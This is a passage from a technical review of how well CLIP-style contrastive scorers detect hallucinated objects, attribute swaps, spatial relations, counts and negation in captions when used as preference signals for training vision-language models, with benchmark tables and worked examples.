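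The additive picture also implies that one invented object in a long description may hardly change the score. If a caption's vector is an equally weighted sum of k unrelated things, replacing one of them lowers its cosine with the original by 1/k, which is 0.25 for four things and 0.05 for twenty. Kang and colleagues saw a related effect in COCO photographs. The more objects an image contained, the lower its average cosine with the label of any one of them, and beyond six to eight objects the cosine was about the same as for images of random noise.

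### When weight on the image score helps a policy

A noisy or partly blind score could still improve a policy that pays too little attention to the picture. Zhou and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Calibrated Self-Rewarding, which ranks responses by a weighted sum of the CLIP score and the policy's own confidence. Their Theorem 5.1 replaces images, prompts and responses with vectors of real numbers:

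- The image x_v and the prompt x_t are independent, and each is a low-dimensional signal plus noise.
- CLIP has had unlimited training data, and its encoders project each input onto its signal.
- The true response is a weighted sum of image and prompt, plus noise. The policy's response follows a Gaussian distribution centred on V₁x_v + V₂x_t, where V₁ and V₂ are its own weights.
- The policy's confidence in a response y falls with the squared distance from that centre. The CLIP score is the dot product of the image's embedding and the response's.

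Write w for the weight on the CLIP score and 1 − w for the weight on confidence. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the highest-scoring response:

$$y = V_1x_v + V_2x_t + \frac{w}{2(1-w)}\,s$$

Here s is the image signal that CLIP recovers. (The paper's proof omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Training on such responses adds image signal to the policy's output, and a larger w adds more. Under the theorem, if the true response depends mostly on the image while the policy's depends mostly on the prompt, some positive w gives a lower expected error than w = 0. Error here measures how far the best linear prediction from the response is from an outcome that depends on the true response.

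A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the image v and the prompt t are independent with variance 1, the truth is 0.9v + 0.1t, and the policy ignores the image and answers t. The best prediction of the truth from t alone has an error of 0.81. With w = 2/3, the response becomes t + v, and the best prediction from it has an error of 0.32.

The paper uses λ differently in its reward formula and its theorem. In the reward formula, λ multiplies the CLIP score, and the experiments set it to 0.9. In the theorem, λ = 1 means the CLIP score has no weight, and the proof multiplies the policy's confidence by λ, even though the formula printed in the theory section still multiplies the CLIP score by λ. "There exists λ < 1" therefore means that some weight on the CLIP score helps. Under the reward formula, the same statement would mean that some weight on the policy's confidence helps.

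The result is believable but modest. It doesn't establish which weight is best, and it assumes that the method finds the highest-scoring of all possible responses, when in practice it picks from a handful of samples. It also doesn't cover binding, because the model contains no objects, attributes or words that a caption could combine wrongly. The theorem assumes that CLIP recovers the image signal. If that signal includes which colour belongs to which shape, the theorem assumes the ability that is in doubt. If the signal leaves it out, the CLIP score can't supply it, and the theorem still holds, even for a scorer that gives a red cube and a blue sphere the same vector as a blue cube and a red sphere.

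## Tests on invented objects and long captions

In theory, an invented object should be the easiest error for a contrastive scorer to catch. Tests on trained scorers partly support this, but mostly with short captions. Policies often write long captions, where the wrong word may have little or no effect on the score.

### The test behind CLIP-DPO

Before training anything, Ouali and colleagues checked whether CLIP could catch errors that a policy misses. They took 1,000 captions from a set of detailed image descriptions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each, with an existence, attribute or relation error. They then used a 2023 policy, LLaVA-1.5 7B, to compute the likelihood of every version given the image. It gave the false caption the higher likelihood in 61 existence cases, 76 attribute cases and 119 relation cases. They compared CLIP scores on these cases only, and CLIP ranked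 the true caption higher in 83% of the existence cases and at least 59% of each of the other two types.

LLaVA is wrong in all of these cases by construction, so CLIP should be compared with a coin toss, which would get half of them right. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for 83% of 61 captions runs from about 72% to 90%, well above chance. For 59%, it runs from 48% to 69% with 76 captions, or from 50% to 67% with 119. The test is therefore decent evidence that CLIP can detect invented objects, but 59% is little evidence that it does better than guessing.

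A bigger problem is that Ouali and colleagues don't report how CLIP did on the captions LLaVA had already ranked correctly. For existence errors, there were 939 of these. CLIP corrected about 51 of LLaVA's 61 mistakes, so it would make more mistakes than LLaVA overall if it got more than about 51 of the other 939 wrong, an error rate of 5.4%. It could easily exceed that rate. When Hessel and colleagues replaced one noun phrase in a caption with a wrong one, CLIP failed to prefer the true caption 12.8% of the time, although their captions came from a different dataset.

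Looking only at LLaVA's mistakes is defensible. A policy mostly generates text to which it assigns high probability, so the false captions it ranks above true ones are the closest to what it would produce. But CLIP-DPO doesn't limit its training pairs to those mistakes. CLIP ranks all the candidates, so any of the policy's correct rankings that CLIP reverses can end up in the training data along with its corrections.

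### One true caption among 28

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder test, OHD-Caps. It uses 500 photographs each from COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps, which includes objects missing from COCO. Each photograph comes with one correct caption and 27 altered ones. A scorer succeeds only if it gives the correct caption the highest score of the 28, which guessing would achieve 3.6% of the time.

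To make the altered captions, Liu and colleagues used a segmentation model to list the objects in the photograph. They then picked three absent objects from each of POPE's three categories (random, popular and adversarial). GPT-4 added each possible combination of one, two or three objects from the same category to the original caption, which gave seven altered captions per category and 21 in total. For the other six, GPT-4 removed one or two objects that are in the photograph. If the caption didn't mention those objects, GPT-4 changed another detail, such as a colour.

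The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each scorer gave the correct caption the top score.

| Scorer | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| DFN2B CLIP L/14 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 23.2 | 32.9 |
| SigLIP SoViT-400m | 50.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 62.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 48.7 |

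The DFN model is related to the scorer in CLIP-DPO but smaller. BLIP-2 did best, but it isn't a contrastive scorer in this test, because the part that Liu and colleagues used processes image and text together. The choice of contrastive scorer matters a lot, since the best SigLIP succeeded about twice as often as OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

These figures are low partly because the correct caption has to win 27 comparisons. A scorer that won each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on only 19% of photographs, as ViT-L/14 does. The comparisons are not independent, since each absent object appears in four of the seven captions in its group, so the true rate for a single comparison is probably below 94%. It could be compatible with the 83% in the CLIP-DPO test. OHD-Caps also illustrates that ranking more candidates gives a false one more chances to come out on top.

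The six captions with something removed are less complete, but everything in them may be true. If a scorer ranks first a caption that leaves out a tennis racquet, for example, OHD-Caps counts that as a failure even though the caption may contain no hallucination. The segmentation model may also have missed some objects, in which case a few of the "invented" ones are really in the image.

### What fine-tuning changed

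Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 16,000 other photographs from COCO and Flickr30K, each with altered captions made in the same way. They added these captions to the wrong texts in the contrastive loss. They also added two smaller loss terms. One keeps a minimum gap between the scores of the correct caption and every wrong one. The other keeps the altered captions scoring above those of unrelated photographs, since most of what they describe is right. The average success rate rose from 14.3% to 82.5% for ViT-B/32, and from 23.3% to 88.8% for a high-resolution ViT-L/14. Nearly all of the gain came from the altered captions, as ViT-B/32 reached 80.1% without the two extra terms. ViT-B/32 also reached 82.0% on NoCaps, which supplied no training photographs.

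Training on just 160 photographs raised the larger model's score from about 20% to 60%. CLIP may have learned this fast because it already represents the objects and needed only a small adjustment to give them enough weight. Or it may have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing, since GPT-4 wrote the altered captions in both the training and test sets, while people wrote the correct ones.

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, compared CLIP's vectors before and after this training. The text vectors of correct and false captions had shifted by clearly different amounts. The image vectors had also moved, but by about the same amount whether or not the original CLIP had picked the right caption. Both explanations fit these results, and either way the useful change seems to be mostly in the text encoder. Oh and Hwang also noticed that when the original CLIP made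 mistakes, it tended to choose captions with extra objects, such as a car and a chair added to a street scene, while the fine-tuned one tended to choose captions with a changed object. For one photograph of children with a tennis racquet, the fine-tuned CLIP picked a caption about dogs and a frisbee.

Liu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model, with the fine-tuned image encoder in place of the usual one, which helped somewhat. With full fine-tuning, F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 77.2 to 84.9. Long descriptions of COCO photographs barely improved, with CHAIR_S falling from 56.4% to 55.0% at about the same length and coverage. Part of the gain on questions came from the model answering "yes" less often. On POPE-style questions about Flickr30K photographs, its share of "yes" answers fell from 73.1% to 56.8%. LLaVA takes only the image encoder from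 CLIP, so it couldn't benefit from what the text encoder had learned.

Oh and Hwang cite a fall in POPE accuracy on COCO, from 85.4% to 81.2%, as a sign that the new encoder can do harm. The 81.2% is probably a misprint. In the same column, Liu and colleagues report that 90.9% of the retrained model's "yes" answers were right and that it said "yes" for 85.1% of the objects present. Half the questions are about present objects, so those figures imply an accuracy of about 88%. The accuracy on Flickr30K, a few rows down, is also 81.2%.

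The training also made CLIP itself less accurate on some image classification tests. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the larger model fell from 76.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet and from 52.4% to 43.6% on a set of traffic signs.

### Scoring the nouns separately

Oh and Hwang's own proposal, F-CLIPScore, involves no training. A parser extracts the N nouns in a caption s, CLIP scores the whole caption and then each noun by itself, and the result is the plain average:

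$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

The dog in the orange vest can serve as an example again, with invented figures on the usual scale of 100 times the cosine. The true caption scores 31.0, and "dog", "vest" and "grass" score 25, 22 and 22, so the average of these four scores is 25.0. The caption with the orange ball scores slightly higher as a whole, at 31.2, but "ball" alone scores only 17, which lowers that caption's average to 23.4 and ranks it below the true caption.

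With OpenAI's ViT-L, this method raised the success rate on OHD-Caps from 22.6% to 62.2% on both COCO and Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. It did so without changing either encoder, which means that CLIP's image vector often contains the information that an object is missing, but the single score for the whole caption does not reflect it. The comparison with other judges covers an extension of this idea, detecting which phrase of a caption is wrong.

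F-CLIPScore still scores 22 to 39 points below CLIP fine-tuned on OHD-Caps, which reached between 84.0% and 89.2% on the three datasets in Oh and Hwang's own reproduction. Some of that gap may reflect GPT-4's style, which only the fine-tuned model had a chance to learn, and some surely comes from the averaging. Any noun that scores below the current average lowers it, whether or not the object is there. If the dog also wears a small collar and "collar" scores 20, the caption that mentions it gets 24.0, which is lower than the score of the caption that doesn't. As a source of preferences, F-CLIPScore would therefore tend to favour captions that name only a few prominent things. It also gives no extra help when a caption gets the dog's colour wrong or says it is sitting instead of standing, because the nouns stay the same.

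Oh and Hwang also used the score to filter training data for a policy built from ViT-L and the language model Llama 2 7B. Training on the top 70% of the data raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%. At the other four filtering rates, accuracy was between 50.1% and 51.8%, about what guessing would give, so the 55.5% result may well be noise.

### One false object in a long caption

OHD-Caps uses ordinary short captions, while a policy asked to describe an image in detail may write several paragraphs. CLIP compresses the whole text into one vector, so a single mistake competes with everything the caption gets right. The additive picture from the theory gives a rough idea of the effect, if the image's vector is likewise an equally weighted sum of the things it shows. Adding one invented object to a caption that names k real ones then multiplies the cosine by

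$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}$$

The score starts at a cosine of .30 and falls by .040 if the caption names three real objects, but by only .007 if it names twenty.

Adding errors to long captions changed CLIP scores only slightly in a test by Li and colleagues. They took detailed human captions averaging 150 words and edited them automatically. Some edits changed a colour, number, size or spatial word, some replaced the end of the caption with the end of another, and some shuffled the text and dropped parts of it. Li and colleagues scored 22,000 pairs with CLIP ViT-B/32, and the median score was .303 for the originals and .294 for the edited versions. Only about a quarter of the edits lowered the score by .008 or more. CLIP-DPO uses a pair of captions only if their scores differ by roughly .020, so most of these errors would change the score too little for it to use the pair.

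In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after CLIP's token limit, so the score did not change. OpenAI's CLIP accepts 77 tokens, including the start and end markers, which *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) puts at about three or four sentences. SigLIP accepts 64 tokens.

Truncation explains only part of the small effect. If 43% of the edits lay outside the window and a quarter of all edits moved the score by .008 or more, then more than half of the edits inside the window moved it by less than that. Most of the edits did not invent objects, which might be easier to detect than a changed colour or a reshuffled sentence, but about a sixth of the edits in a closely related set were spliced endings, which add whole sentences about another picture.

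CLIP's text limit matters more as policies produce longer captions. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B, a policy from 2025, writes captions averaging 245 words for COCO photographs. CLIP can process less than a third of a caption that long. Wang and colleagues found that invented objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a response, so CLIP misses much of the text where errors are most common. CLIP-DPO avoids this problem in its training data by filtering out long captions after ranking them and before forming training pairs, but the pairs therefore contain no examples of errors that appear only late in a long answer.

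### Early words count for more

The position of text within a caption affects retrieval even when the whole caption fits inside the window. Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of detailed captions, 47 tokens on average, and put copies of "This is a photo." in front of them, which pushed the text back without adding information. All four types of scorer they tested became worse at finding the right image for each caption: OpenAI's CLIP, an open CLIP trained on LAION, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The two SigLIP models lost a lot of accuracy after only one or two copies. Swapping the two caption sentences also lowered accuracy for all four, with SigLIP 2 losing the most, 8.5 points. A model that does well on OHD-Caps isn't necessarily the best choice for longer text.

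Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to detailed captions, accepts 248 tokens but still relies heavily on the first sentence. Its accuracy at finding the right image fell by 9.7 points when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of a caption, and by 17.1 points when they removed the first. Detailed captions usually open with a summary of the whole picture, so in training Long-CLIP can match most images from that sentence alone. Finding an image among thousands is a different task from noticing one false detail, but a scorer that gives later sentences little weight will presumably do badly at both.

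Long-CLIP's scores also fall when the caption gets more informative. For correct image-caption pairs, the average cosine similarity with the image was .320 for the summary sentence alone and .308 for the full caption. The true details in the full caption lowered the score, although under the additive picture they should have raised it. The drop was larger than the one a typical planted error caused in Li and colleagues' test, but the two tests used different models and captions.

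This may explain part of the 83% in the CLIP-DPO test. GPT-4 made its existence errors by adding something to the caption, so if true additions also lower the score, some of CLIP's apparent successes may only reflect higher scores for shorter text. A control with true additions would settle this, but Ouali and colleagues don't report one. They do at least require the two captions in each training pair to have similar lengths. In OHD-Caps, where captions are short, the opposite seems to happen, since Oh and Hwang found that the original CLIP gave higher scores to captions with extra objects.

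### Large objects, first objects and printed text

In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) studied how much each object contributes to CLIP's vectors. They rendered images of two to five everyday objects so they could control each object's size. To test the text encoder, they took a caption listing four objects and checked which single-object text had the most similar vector. With OpenAI's CLIP, that text named the first object in 50% of cases and the last in only 7%. To test the image encoder, they used images with one large object and three small ones. The nearest single-object image showed the large object in 65% of cases with CLIP and 78% with SigLIP.

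Both biases also appear with real photographs and captions from COCO, but less strongly. With OpenAI's CLIP, the first object in a caption was nearest 35% of the time, and each of the next three was nearest between 20% and 22% of the time.

Abbasi and colleagues think that the text encoder's bias toward the first object mentioned grew out of the image encoder's bias toward large objects. A large object covers more of the patches that the image encoder divides a picture into, so it gets more of the encoder's attention. In a sample of 200,000 LAION captions, the largest object usually came early in the text. A text encoder that learns to match such images will therefore learn to stress the first object. Two encoders trained on text alone favoured the last object instead. The preference for the first object kept growing across checkpoints of a CLIP model taken after 2 to 10 billion training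 samples.

They then tested how this affects the detection of invented objects. In the easy version, the true caption names the largest object first, and the false caption replaces it with something absent from the image. In the hard version, the true caption names the largest object last, and the false caption starts with a real object and ends with the absent one. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each scorer recognised the true caption.

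| Scorer | Rendered images, easy | Rendered images, hard | COCO, easy | COCO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 99.6 | 52.2 | 63.5 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP | 99.5 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 39.5 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 100.0 | 67.5 | 71.2 | 54.2 |

If each case is a choice between two captions, as the examples in the paper suggest, then OpenAI's CLIP preferred the false caption for nearly three in four COCO photographs. But the hard version is unfairly difficult because it pairs unnatural true captions with realistic false ones, which put a real and prominent object first and the invented one at the end. In one example, the true caption has the inverted order "Looking out the side of a car door window is an adorable dog", while the false one has the natural order with "mirror" in place of "window". Two captions from the same policy would both normally start with the dog. The error rate on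 a policy's own captions probably lies somewhere between the rates for the two versions.

Other work on the image encoder supports this. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) describes a bias towards the centre of the picture, with some concepts disappearing when the object is elsewhere. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) used heat maps to show which regions CLIP responds to. When a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated a photograph, the response to "person" fell outside that object, in seemingly random places. An invented object is likely to be a minor one, such as the ball at the dog's feet. A scorer with these biases is poor at detecting small objects near the edge even when they are present, so it will lower a caption's score only slightly when they are missing.

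Printed text in the image also affects the score. When Ouali and colleagues sorted their training images into text, people, objects and scenes, the captions for images of text had the highest CLIP scores, while the other three categories scored about the same. They therefore reduced the share of text images, because a minimum score would otherwise have kept too many of them. CLIP-DPO only compares captions of the same image, so a high score for text images in general doesn't favour one caption over another. CLIP could still distort the choice if it gives higher scores to captions that repeat the printed words. This is plausible, because captions on the web often repeat them, but average scores for categories of images can't establish it.

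## Tests on attributes, relations, counts and negation

A caption can name only things that are in the picture and still get their colours, positions or number wrong. Since 2022, several benchmarks have measured how well contrastive scorers catch such errors. Most of the results are for OpenAI's 2021 CLIP, in its ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14 size, and most are much worse than the results for captions in which an object is swapped for one that isn't in the picture.

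### The same words in a different order

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model. Their benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 test cases, and each wrong caption contains the same words as the correct one in a different order. The relation and attribute tests use photographs from Visual Genome, a large annotated collection, cropped to the two objects named in the caption.

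- **Relations.** The scorer chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", across 48 relations.
- **Attributes.** For a picture of a crouched cat and an open door, the false caption makes the cat open and the door crouched.
- **Word order.** It picks a COCO or Flickr30K caption out of a set that includes four scrambled versions.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices for CLIP ViT-B/32, for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, and for NegCLIP, a version that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on swapped captions.

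| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30K | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |

CLIP isn't a strict bag-of-words model, because it scores above the 20% that such a model would get on word order. But the 59% for relations overstates its accuracy, because that average gives every relation equal weight, however many cases it has. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up about 65% of the relation cases, and CLIP got 49% on each. CLIP's accuracy on spatial relations is about 50% when every case counts equally, not the 56% in the paper.

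Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked why the usual retrieval tests, in which a model finds the right caption for a photograph among thousands, had not revealed this weakness. They shuffled the words of every caption and reran the tests. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 59% of Flickr30K photographs, compared with 78% for intact captions. On COCO, the figure fell from 50% to 34%. The researchers call such losses marginal, which seems to understate a drop of a quarter to a third, but a scorer can clearly keep most of its accuracy on these tests without word order. This fits the theoretical argument that contrastive training does little to make a model learn word order.

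NegCLIP's training batches include a copy of every caption with two of its nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped, along with photographs that closely resemble those already in the batch. This training raised accuracy from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 58% to 97% on "holding", but accuracy stayed at 50% on both left-right relations and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". NegCLIP may therefore have learned partly to recognise captions that are absurd whatever the photograph shows, such as "the shirt is wearing the man". That would not help with "the tree is to the left of the car", which is as plausible as its reverse.

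### Benchmarks that need no image

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that this was a general problem. It tested two models given only text, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar, and took the caption each scored higher as its answer. On nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models. The wrong captions included "Sheep is hardwood" and "Olives and grapes inside a plate".

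For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible but false versions of COCO captions, and had people remove any that happened to be true. They then kept a subset of 7,512 on which both blind models scored about 50%, no better than chance. Other traces of ChatGPT's style could remain, but the original CLIP had no training that would teach it to exploit them.

| Change to the true caption | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-H/14 | People |
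|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 94.1 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Object added | 78.3 | 92.1 | 99 |
| Attribute replaced | 79.2 | 84.8 | 99 |
| Attribute added | 71.5 | 85.8 | 99 |
| Relation replaced | 65.2 | 71.8 | 97 |
| Attributes swapped | 62.3 | 73.1 | 100 |
| Objects swapped | 60.2 | 67.5 | 99 |

The figures are percentages of pairs in which the true caption scored higher, and guessing would give 50%. The order of difficulty is close to what the theory predicts. The main exception is that OpenAI's model detected added objects much less often than replaced ones. Oh and Hwang's observation that the original CLIP tends to favour captions with extra objects may explain this. The LAION model is the better guide to CLIP-DPO because it has the same architecture as that method's scorer, although its training data is different. None of the 17 models exceeded 75% on replaced relations or on either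 kind of swap. Within OpenAI's family, ViT-L/14 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/32 on four of the seven types.

NegCLIP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on COCO mostly disappeared on the new benchmark, SugarCrepe. On swapped captions made with the old rules, NegCLIP scored 94%, compared with 69% for ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, NegCLIP scored 75% and ordinary fine-tuning 71%. The original CLIP scored 63% there, so most of NegCLIP's improvement came from training on COCO, which also supplied SugarCrepe's photographs.

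### Where the binding gets lost

CLIP confuses captions that swap two objects' colours, even though its image and text vectors each record which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) report both findings in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, using three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals, but each attribute always appears on the same side of the picture, which a classifier could exploit. They made PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut.

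Koishigarina and colleagues first tested whether CLIP ViT-L/14 scored a correct caption, such as "yellow sphere and red cube", higher than the same caption with the colours swapped. They then kept the encoder frozen and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on its output vectors. Each probe predicted the colour or texture of one kind of object, such as the cube, from either the image vector or the text vector alone. The test scenes had combinations of objects and colours that were absent from the probes' training data.

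| Dataset | Right caption over swapped one | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | Right caption, after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

(For the caption choice, the paper's results table gives slightly different figures on the test scenes, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50.)

The binding information is therefore in both vectors, although the paper's baseline for the probes is too low. Guessing among eight colours gives 0.12, but a probe could be right about half the time using a vector that recorded only which two colours are present. A fairer comparison is the control experiment, in which Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from scratch to identify the colours in a scene without having to link them to objects. On CLEVR, probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for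 images and 0.85 for text. CLIP's 0.96 for images is well above the control, but its text result is less striking.

Adding objects to the CLEVR scenes lowered the image probes' scores from about 0.9 to around 0.6, while the text probes' scores stayed above 0.8. In another test, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the image. Comparing the image with captions that did or didn't mention the red sphere gave results no better than chance.

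The last column of the table shows the results after the repair. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged but multiplied every text vector by one learned matrix before taking its dot product with the image vector. They trained the matrix with CLIP's own loss, adding swapped captions as extra wrong answers. They also compared the directions that the image and text probes use to read colours. The cosine between these directions rose from 0.09–0.20 before the repair to 0.65–0.78 after it.

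The repair works less well on photographs. A matrix for ViT-B/32, trained on COCO, raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. But a matrix trained without swapped captions reached 69%, so much of the gain again came from training on COCO. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from category names fell from 56% to 46%. The matrix also scored only 1.29% in a CLEVR test on colour-shape pairs missing from its training data, such as a brown cube. This fits the later finding by Uselis and colleagues that CLIP's rule for combining a colour with a shape varies from one combination to the next.

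Preference training uses only the ranking by raw cosine. A probe can learn which direction in the image vector represents "the cube is red", but the cosine depends on the direction the text encoder supplies, which for this fact is nearly at right angles to the useful one. On two-object scenes like these, the preference label is therefore little better than chance. Roughly half the pairs push the policy towards the correct binding and half push it away, so the policy learns almost nothing about binding, regardless of how much binding information the image encoder has recorded.

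A policy such as LLaVA-1.5 shares its image encoder with the CLIP-style scorer but has its own connecting module, so in principle it could use the binding information better than the scorer does. It may not in practice, since an earlier study cited by Koishigarina and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at the same kind of search task.

### Positions

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took their own photographs for the What'sUp benchmark, described in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, because photographs with many objects make it hard to test spatial words in isolation. The benchmark has 820 photographs in sets of four. One set, for example, shows a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of the same table. The four captions differ only in the preposition, so a scorer can't succeed by favoring the usual arrangement of a mug on a table.

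On What'sUp, CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for 31% of the photographs and ViT-L/14 for 26%, where guessing gives 25% and people got 100%. On COCO photographs with two options, such as left or right, the two models scored 47% and 50%. NegCLIP was hardly better, with 34% on What'sUp and 47% on COCO. The best model that processes image and text together reached only 48% on What'sUp.

As a control, Kamath and colleagues edited 25 of the same objects to be red, yellow, green or blue and asked for each object's colour in the same four-way format. The CLIP models got every one right. CLIP therefore recognises colours very well when there is one main object, and its trouble with colour swaps lies in binding each colour to the right object.

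Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only about 0.2% of the web captions in LAION-2B, a training set for open CLIP models. Many of those are ambiguous, since "left" can mean the viewer's left or that of the person in the picture. Training the linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues on swapped attributes did not change accuracy on What'sUp, but training it on half of the spatial data raised accuracy on the other half from 31% to 54%.

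### Counts

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, which has 540 images, 60 for each number from two to ten. The scorer rates each image against its original caption and eight copies, each with a different number. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave the right number the highest score 32% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its answers were off by 1.5 on average, about half the error of random guessing, so its scores do carry some information about quantity. But such a scorer will often miss small counting errors, such as when a policy writes "three dogs" for a picture of two.

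The paper explains that captions rarely give exact numbers for large groups, since people write "a group of" instead, and that the objects' names are usually enough to identify the right image. CLIP was then fine-tuned with copies of captions in which the number was changed to a wrong one, after an object detector had confirmed the original number. This raised accuracy to 76%. Fine-tuning on the same checked captions without the wrong-number copies gave only 44%, and using wrong-number copies of unchecked captions gave 50%. ImageNet accuracy did not fall. CountBench is probably easier than the photographs given to a policy, because many of its images with high counts are simple graphics or neat product arrangements.

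### Negation

Scorers make mostly random errors on colour swaps but consistent errors on negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested whether scorers could pick the true statement about an image from four. Each statement affirms an object ("This image includes A"), denies one, or does both. CLIP's accuracy on COCO images was 39%, the highest among the CLIP models they tested.

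On another photograph collection, VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true statement said something was present and 3% when it said something was absent. Guessing would give 25%. For a photograph of a dog and no cat, a scorer that ignores the word "not" scores the false statement "This image does not include a dog" higher than the true statement "This image does not include a cat", because the false one names something in the picture. Models up to ViT-H/14 size did no better on the benchmark, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, another recent scorer.

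These errors could do more harm in preference training than random ones, because a policy can learn a consistent bias. For example, one of two otherwise identical descriptions might correctly add "there are no people in the scene". A scorer that treats this as a mention of people will tend to rank that description lower, and the policy would then learn to avoid true statements of absence.

Fine-tuning on millions of captions with negation raised CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39% to 54%, which is still low. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of pre-training captions contain negation and warns that fine-tuning the text encoder may overwrite what it has already learned. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also considers the problem unsolved and attributes it both to missing data and to how models compare image and text.

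### True captions in other words

All of these tests check whether a false caption scores lower than a true one. A good scorer should also give similar scores to two true captions with different wording. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. They added a second true caption to existing pairs of true and false captions. For example, the true caption "cutting board next to pan" is grouped with the false caption "cutting board far from pan" and a second true caption, "cutting board near pan". A scorer succeeds only if both true captions score higher than the false one.

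CLIP's accuracy dropped by 12.9 points when the second true caption was included, according to the abstract (the introduction gives 14.9). Part of the drop occurs because the test is harder, since random ranking succeeds half the time with two captions and a third of the time with three. People succeeded 99% of the time. Models fine-tuned on hard negatives lost up to 38.7 points, far more than the harder test can explain, because their training had taught them to treat any change to a caption as making it wrong.

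In one example from the paper, CLIP gave a picture of brown grass a cosine similarity of 0.236 with "brown grass", 0.240 with the false "blue grass" and 0.249 with "chestnut grass". The synonym changed the score about three times as much as the falsehood did. A model fine-tuned on hard negatives ranked "brown" above "blue" but put "chestnut" last. A model fine-tuned on both false and true rewrites ranked both true captions above the false one. A policy's candidate descriptions nearly always differ in wording as well as in accuracy, so some of the preference labels will reflect word choice.

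### Newer scorers

Scorers have become much better at retrieval. *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) presents a scorer designed for fine detail and reports retrieval scores of 70% and 72% on DCI, a set of densely captioned images, where OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gets 37% and 36%. On COCO, the corresponding scores are 75% and 59%, against 58% and 37%. These gains are encouraging because detailed captions require attention to more than the main object. They are weak evidence about binding, counting or negation, though, because the shuffled-caption experiments showed that a model can do well at retrieval while using little word order. Newer scorers aren't always better with language. SigLIP 2 lost more accuracy than three older models when Lavoie and colleagues swapped two sentences of a caption.

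### A colour swap, worked through

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a red shirt beside a blue car, and the policy writes two descriptions (all scores here are invented, on the scale of 100 times the cosine):

- "a man in a red shirt beside a blue car" scores 27.4.
- "a man in a blue shirt beside a red car" scores 27.3.

Both captions contain the same words, and every word matches something in the picture. Even at CLIP's maximum multiplier, the gap of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1.1 to 1. SugarCrepe's result for swapped attributes suggests that ViT-L/14 would rank the true caption higher in about 62 of 100 such pairs. If a policy trains on all 100, the DPO loss is lowest when its modelled preference for the true caption is 0.62, not far above its starting value of 0.50. CLIP-DPO requires a gap of roughly 2 points, so it would discard this pair, which avoids the noise but teaches the policy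 nothing about which thing is red.

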